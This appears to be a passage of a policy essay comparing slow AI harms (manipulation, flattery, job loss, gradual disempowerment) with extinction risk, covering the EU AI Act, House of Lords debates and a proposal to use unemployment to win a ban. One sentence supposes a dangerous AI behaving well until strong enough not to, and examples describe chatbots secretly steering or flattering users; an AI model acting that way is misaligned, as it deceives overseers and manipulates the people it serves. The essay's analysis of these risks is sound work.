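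The revised framework tracked a danger only if, among other conditions, its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. That condition excludes most slow harms until it is too late to reverse them. It makes sense for a team deciding whether to release a model next week, but it would be a poor rule for a government.

OpenAI has also signed the European code, so it still has duties concerning manipulation. In May 2026 it announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian law and the code (OpenAI, 2026). The older framework remains in place, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

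Companies have a practical reason to test for manipulation and not for unemployment. Before releasing a model, they can pay volunteers to talk to it and measure how far their opinions move. They cannot test its effect on jobs in the same way, because that depends on how thousands of employers use it. Bengio and colleagues note that even tests on realistic work tasks may not reliably predict changes in employment or wages. The fact that company frameworks omit job loss is therefore weak evidence that it matters less than manipulation.

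### What four responses would protect

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban protects people whose age, disability or poverty makes them vulnerable. Companies that break either rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

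The ban probably covers the chatbot that secretly steers husbands towards divorce firms. A flattering chatbot is a harder case. Regulators need not prove that its developer intended the harm, but they would have to show that flattery was a manipulative technique and that significant harm was likely. The campaign chatbot that argues for a rail line might fall outside the ban, since it is hard to say what significant harm a voter suffers by changing her mind. The ban would not help the translator or the columnist who goes swimming while a chatbot writes his articles. It also would not help the woman who objects to the building plan in the comfortable future, because the system that answers her gives honest reasons.

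Redistribution helps the translator most. A basic income would replace some of her wages but not her influence, and it would do nothing about flattery or lost skills. Governments could also spend the money on jobs in which people learn. A hospital that stops hiring trainee radiologists because AI reads the scans saves their salaries now. When its senior doctors retire, though, it may have nobody who can tell when the AI is wrong. Subsidising trainee posts would protect both the jobs and the skill needed to check the AI.

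A ban on superintelligence would address different fears. It would reduce the risk of extinction if countries enforced it, and it would make the full replacement of human workers less likely. But today's chatbots would remain, along with their flattery and their effects on skills, and employers could still cut many jobs using less powerful systems. Gradual disempowerment does not require superintelligence either, so to prevent it governments would have to ban less powerful systems too, or limit where institutions could use them.

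In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei opposes a general pause but wants the law to require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories. Under his proposal, governments could block dangerous training. If a new model was much stronger than the last, its developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

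These proposals are mainly about dangerous models, but the evaluators could measure manipulation too if the law required it. The waiting period would also slow job loss a little. Suppose a company normally takes eight months to build each generation of models, and each generation triggers a three-month wait. Four generations would then take 44 months instead of 32, giving workers an extra year to adapt. That could help people who need to retrain, but if AI was going to replace nearly all human work, the wait would only delay that by a year.

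The plan could increase or reduce collective influence. Giving an elected government the power to stop a training run increases the public's control over AI companies. But strict rules may be easier for Anthropic to follow than for a small competitor, and could leave a few large companies with even more power. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. A legislature could reduce that risk by exempting companies that do not build the most powerful models.

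### Two debates in the House of Lords

Britain's House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, debated both kinds of danger in 2026. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. The debate was mostly about loss of control, weapons and extinction (Hansard, 2026). The Bishop of Hereford mentioned AI's "potentially catastrophic implications for employment" but said they belonged in another debate.

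Hunt argued that countries had managed to agree on dangerous technology before, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also praised Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment. It proposed a 14-day limit on research on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days, so the rule was ready before anyone needed it.

Baroness Neville-Jones wanted a moratorium but thought it impossible in the short term because she expected President Trump to obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko, an AI researcher, thought it would be unenforceable. Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would keep working on superintelligence in secret, because it would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Secret development is doubtful for now, at least in al-Qaeda's case. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if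 costs keep growing at their recent rate. But Markham could be right later, as better methods reduce the computing power developers need.

The second debate, on 5 June, was about relationships and society. The Archbishop of Canterbury (2026) opened it by grouping several slow harms under the idea of human dignity. She spoke of young people without work, of heavy AI users who "stop thinking for themselves", and of faked content that could leave people believing nothing. The House of Lords Library (2026) had prepared a briefing for members with sections on relationships, work, education, health, the creative industries and the environment, but none on superintelligence or extinction.

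Some peers have discussed slow harms and existential risk together. In one speech recorded in Hansard's *House of Lords* (2026), Lord Knight of Weymouth went from teenagers' AI companions to the "existential threat" of superintelligence. Lord Waldegrave recalled the scientist James Lovelock's remark that machines would keep some of us in a zoo for sentimental reasons, and said he was not sure he wanted his grandchildren to live in one. In January, Lord Strasburger connected superintelligence to the loss of human agency, warning that a small group in control of it could leave most people "obsolete and politically powerless".

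Not everyone in the June debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* thought job loss was a harm. One member with investments in AI companies asked who would want to be an accountant or a lawyer, and compared the end of such work to the invention of the dishwasher. But he also predicted an "age of purposelessness" and complained that nobody in government was preparing for it.

The same minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered both debates. In January she relied mainly on existing regulators and the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models. In June she named a separate response to almost every harm. A task force and a joint unit deal with threats to elections. The Online Safety Act will cover more chatbots, new powers allow ministers to act on children's use of them, and an AI and Future of Work Unit monitors jobs. She also said the AI Security Institute studies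 persuasion and manipulation, so at least one organisation works on harms from both debates.

The debates are only moderate evidence that politicians treat the dangers separately, since any debate needs a subject. The minister's list in June is better evidence. She could name a body for elections, one for jobs and one for dangerous models, but none responsible for finding out whether citizens were losing influence overall.

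### The case for joining the harms

The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, lists both slow and sudden dangers: economic obsolescence, disempowerment, the loss of freedom and dignity, national security risks and extinction. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The demand for public support makes sense even to someone who doubts that superintelligence would kill anyone, because it would give people a say in whether superintelligence should exist.

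The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden. Baroness Foster told the House of Lords that about 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed by January, according to Hansard. The long list of fears may have helped attract such a mixed group, although nobody knows how many would have signed a statement about extinction alone.

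Some British bishops have made the same connection. In May 2026, during the debate on the government's plans for new laws, the Bishop of Oxford spoke about human dignity and online safety, then asked where he could find laws on superintelligent AI, as Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026) records. In June he told the Lords that AI and technology were the top concerns of 100 young people who had met clergy in his diocese, most often because of what AI would do to their careers. He asked for both more investment in entry-level jobs and a "brake" on AI development.

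Treating the harms as one category also helps people notice when one makes another worse. Someone who loses a job may spend more time with a chatbot that flatters him, and may become worse at judging its political advice. A government department that looks only at employment would miss the connection, as would an election official who looks only for foreign propaganda. Such chains are plausible, but researchers have mostly studied one harm at a time, so nobody knows how common they are.

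### Turning unrest over jobs against frontier AI

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose the most ambitious plan for linking the dangers. To prevent an existential catastrophe, they want a long-lasting international ban on research into the most advanced AI, and they think anger over lost jobs could provide the political pressure for it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that preventing small AI accidents might make a ban less likely, because people will not support one until they have seen AI do serious harm. It could therefore be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win support. Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is hard to justify letting people come to harm for such an uncertain benefit. Companies could also dismiss a small accident as a fault they can fix, while a huge one might come too late. There may be no useful accident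 at all if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to.

Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss. It would also bring in trade unions, small businesses and other groups that seldom think about extinction, and unions already have experience working across borders. Sterri and Skjelbred expect that once the crisis was undeniable, these groups could demand that governments freeze AI at a level where it no longer threatened people's work. As a side effect, the freeze would protect everyone from more dangerous systems.

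The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, some workers will find new ones, governments will make small concessions, and people who cannot find work may blame themselves for not having learned the right skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," so they suggest that people who want a ban might, in the short run, have to support faster automation and oppose job protections, taxes on AI and even a basic income.

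Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that this is ethically dubious. They argue that society already lets companies replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. That defence is stronger for a company that wants cheaper goods than for a campaigner who wants people to suffer. The unemployed translator would be a means to someone else's political aim, and she could hardly agree to it, since the campaigners would have to hide what they were doing. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that one group could speed up automation while another organised its victims. They admit that the plan, which they have published in a journal, might fail if the public found out.

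Unemployment could also increase the dangers that the plan is meant to reduce. Sterri and Skjelbred mention skilled people who might turn to terrorism, voters who might choose authoritarian leaders, and international tensions that could make nuclear war more likely. They reply that the alternative, a ban on using AI at work, would probably be weak and temporary. Developers could keep improving their models during the ban, so when it ended, companies would introduce far more powerful systems all at once. A rule that also restricted development, like the moratorium in Hunt's question, would avoid this problem.

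AI companies might also be able to pay for a dangerous system long before enough workers are angry. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that large-scale automation should come before AI that could threaten everyone, because companies have to earn money from each generation of models to pay for the next. But AI companies already earn billions of dollars while American unemployment remains low. If the unions did win, they might ban alignment research too, because it could one day allow companies to build the systems that replace workers.

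People who fear extinction can still ally with people who fear for their jobs, and they need not make anyone poorer to do so. A union could support a moratorium and a campaigner against superintelligence could support better unemployment benefit, each partly in return for the other's help. Sterri and Skjelbred would worry that the benefit might calm the workers. That conflict is a serious problem for the view that dangers with a common cause must have a common remedy.

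### The case for separate duties

Laws work best when people can tell who has to do what. A regulator can order a developer to remove a deceptive feature, and a hospital can require its doctors to work without AI one day a week. If the instruction were only to protect human agency, neither the developer nor the doctors would know what they had to do. A company could claim to comply by offering a free course on using AI wisely, while its chatbot continued to flatter people.

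A single score for slow harms could hide a rise in manipulation behind a fall in unemployment. Different groups producing such a score would also probably disagree, as agencies do when they score companies for investors on environmental record, treatment of people and management combined. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' scores for the same companies and found an average correlation of only 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The scores differed mainly because the agencies measured different things or measured the same things differently.

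A category can also be too broad. If it includes anything that reduces people's agency, it includes addictive television, incomprehensible tax forms and car parks that accept payment only through an app. Critics who want governments to take disempowerment as seriously as a pandemic have good reason to exclude such things. They could count only harms in which people lose the ability to refuse or reverse important decisions. That would exclude app-only car parks, but it would also exclude many cases of job loss, so the category would no longer contain all four harms.

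When responsibility is divided among organisations, each can do its job well while the overall problem gets worse. A labour ministry might find work for displaced translators, and an election regulator might stop foreign propaganda, in the same years that the treasury becomes unable to function without one company's software.

Environmental politics suggests that people can campaign against several harms together and still regulate them separately. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, which brought together people angry about smog, pesticides, oil spills and filthy rivers. By the end of that year President Nixon had created the Environmental Protection Agency out of parts of several departments. But Congress passed separate major laws on air in 1970 and water in 1972, each with its own limits and permits, rather than a general law against harming nature.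 Pollution is much easier to measure than influence, so the precedent is more useful for manipulation and jobs than for disempowerment.

To address the loss of collective influence, a parliament could begin by requiring its public auditor to report each year on which decisions ministries can still make without AI, a duty nobody has now. The auditor could ask some ministries to prove it by switching off their AI systems for a day.
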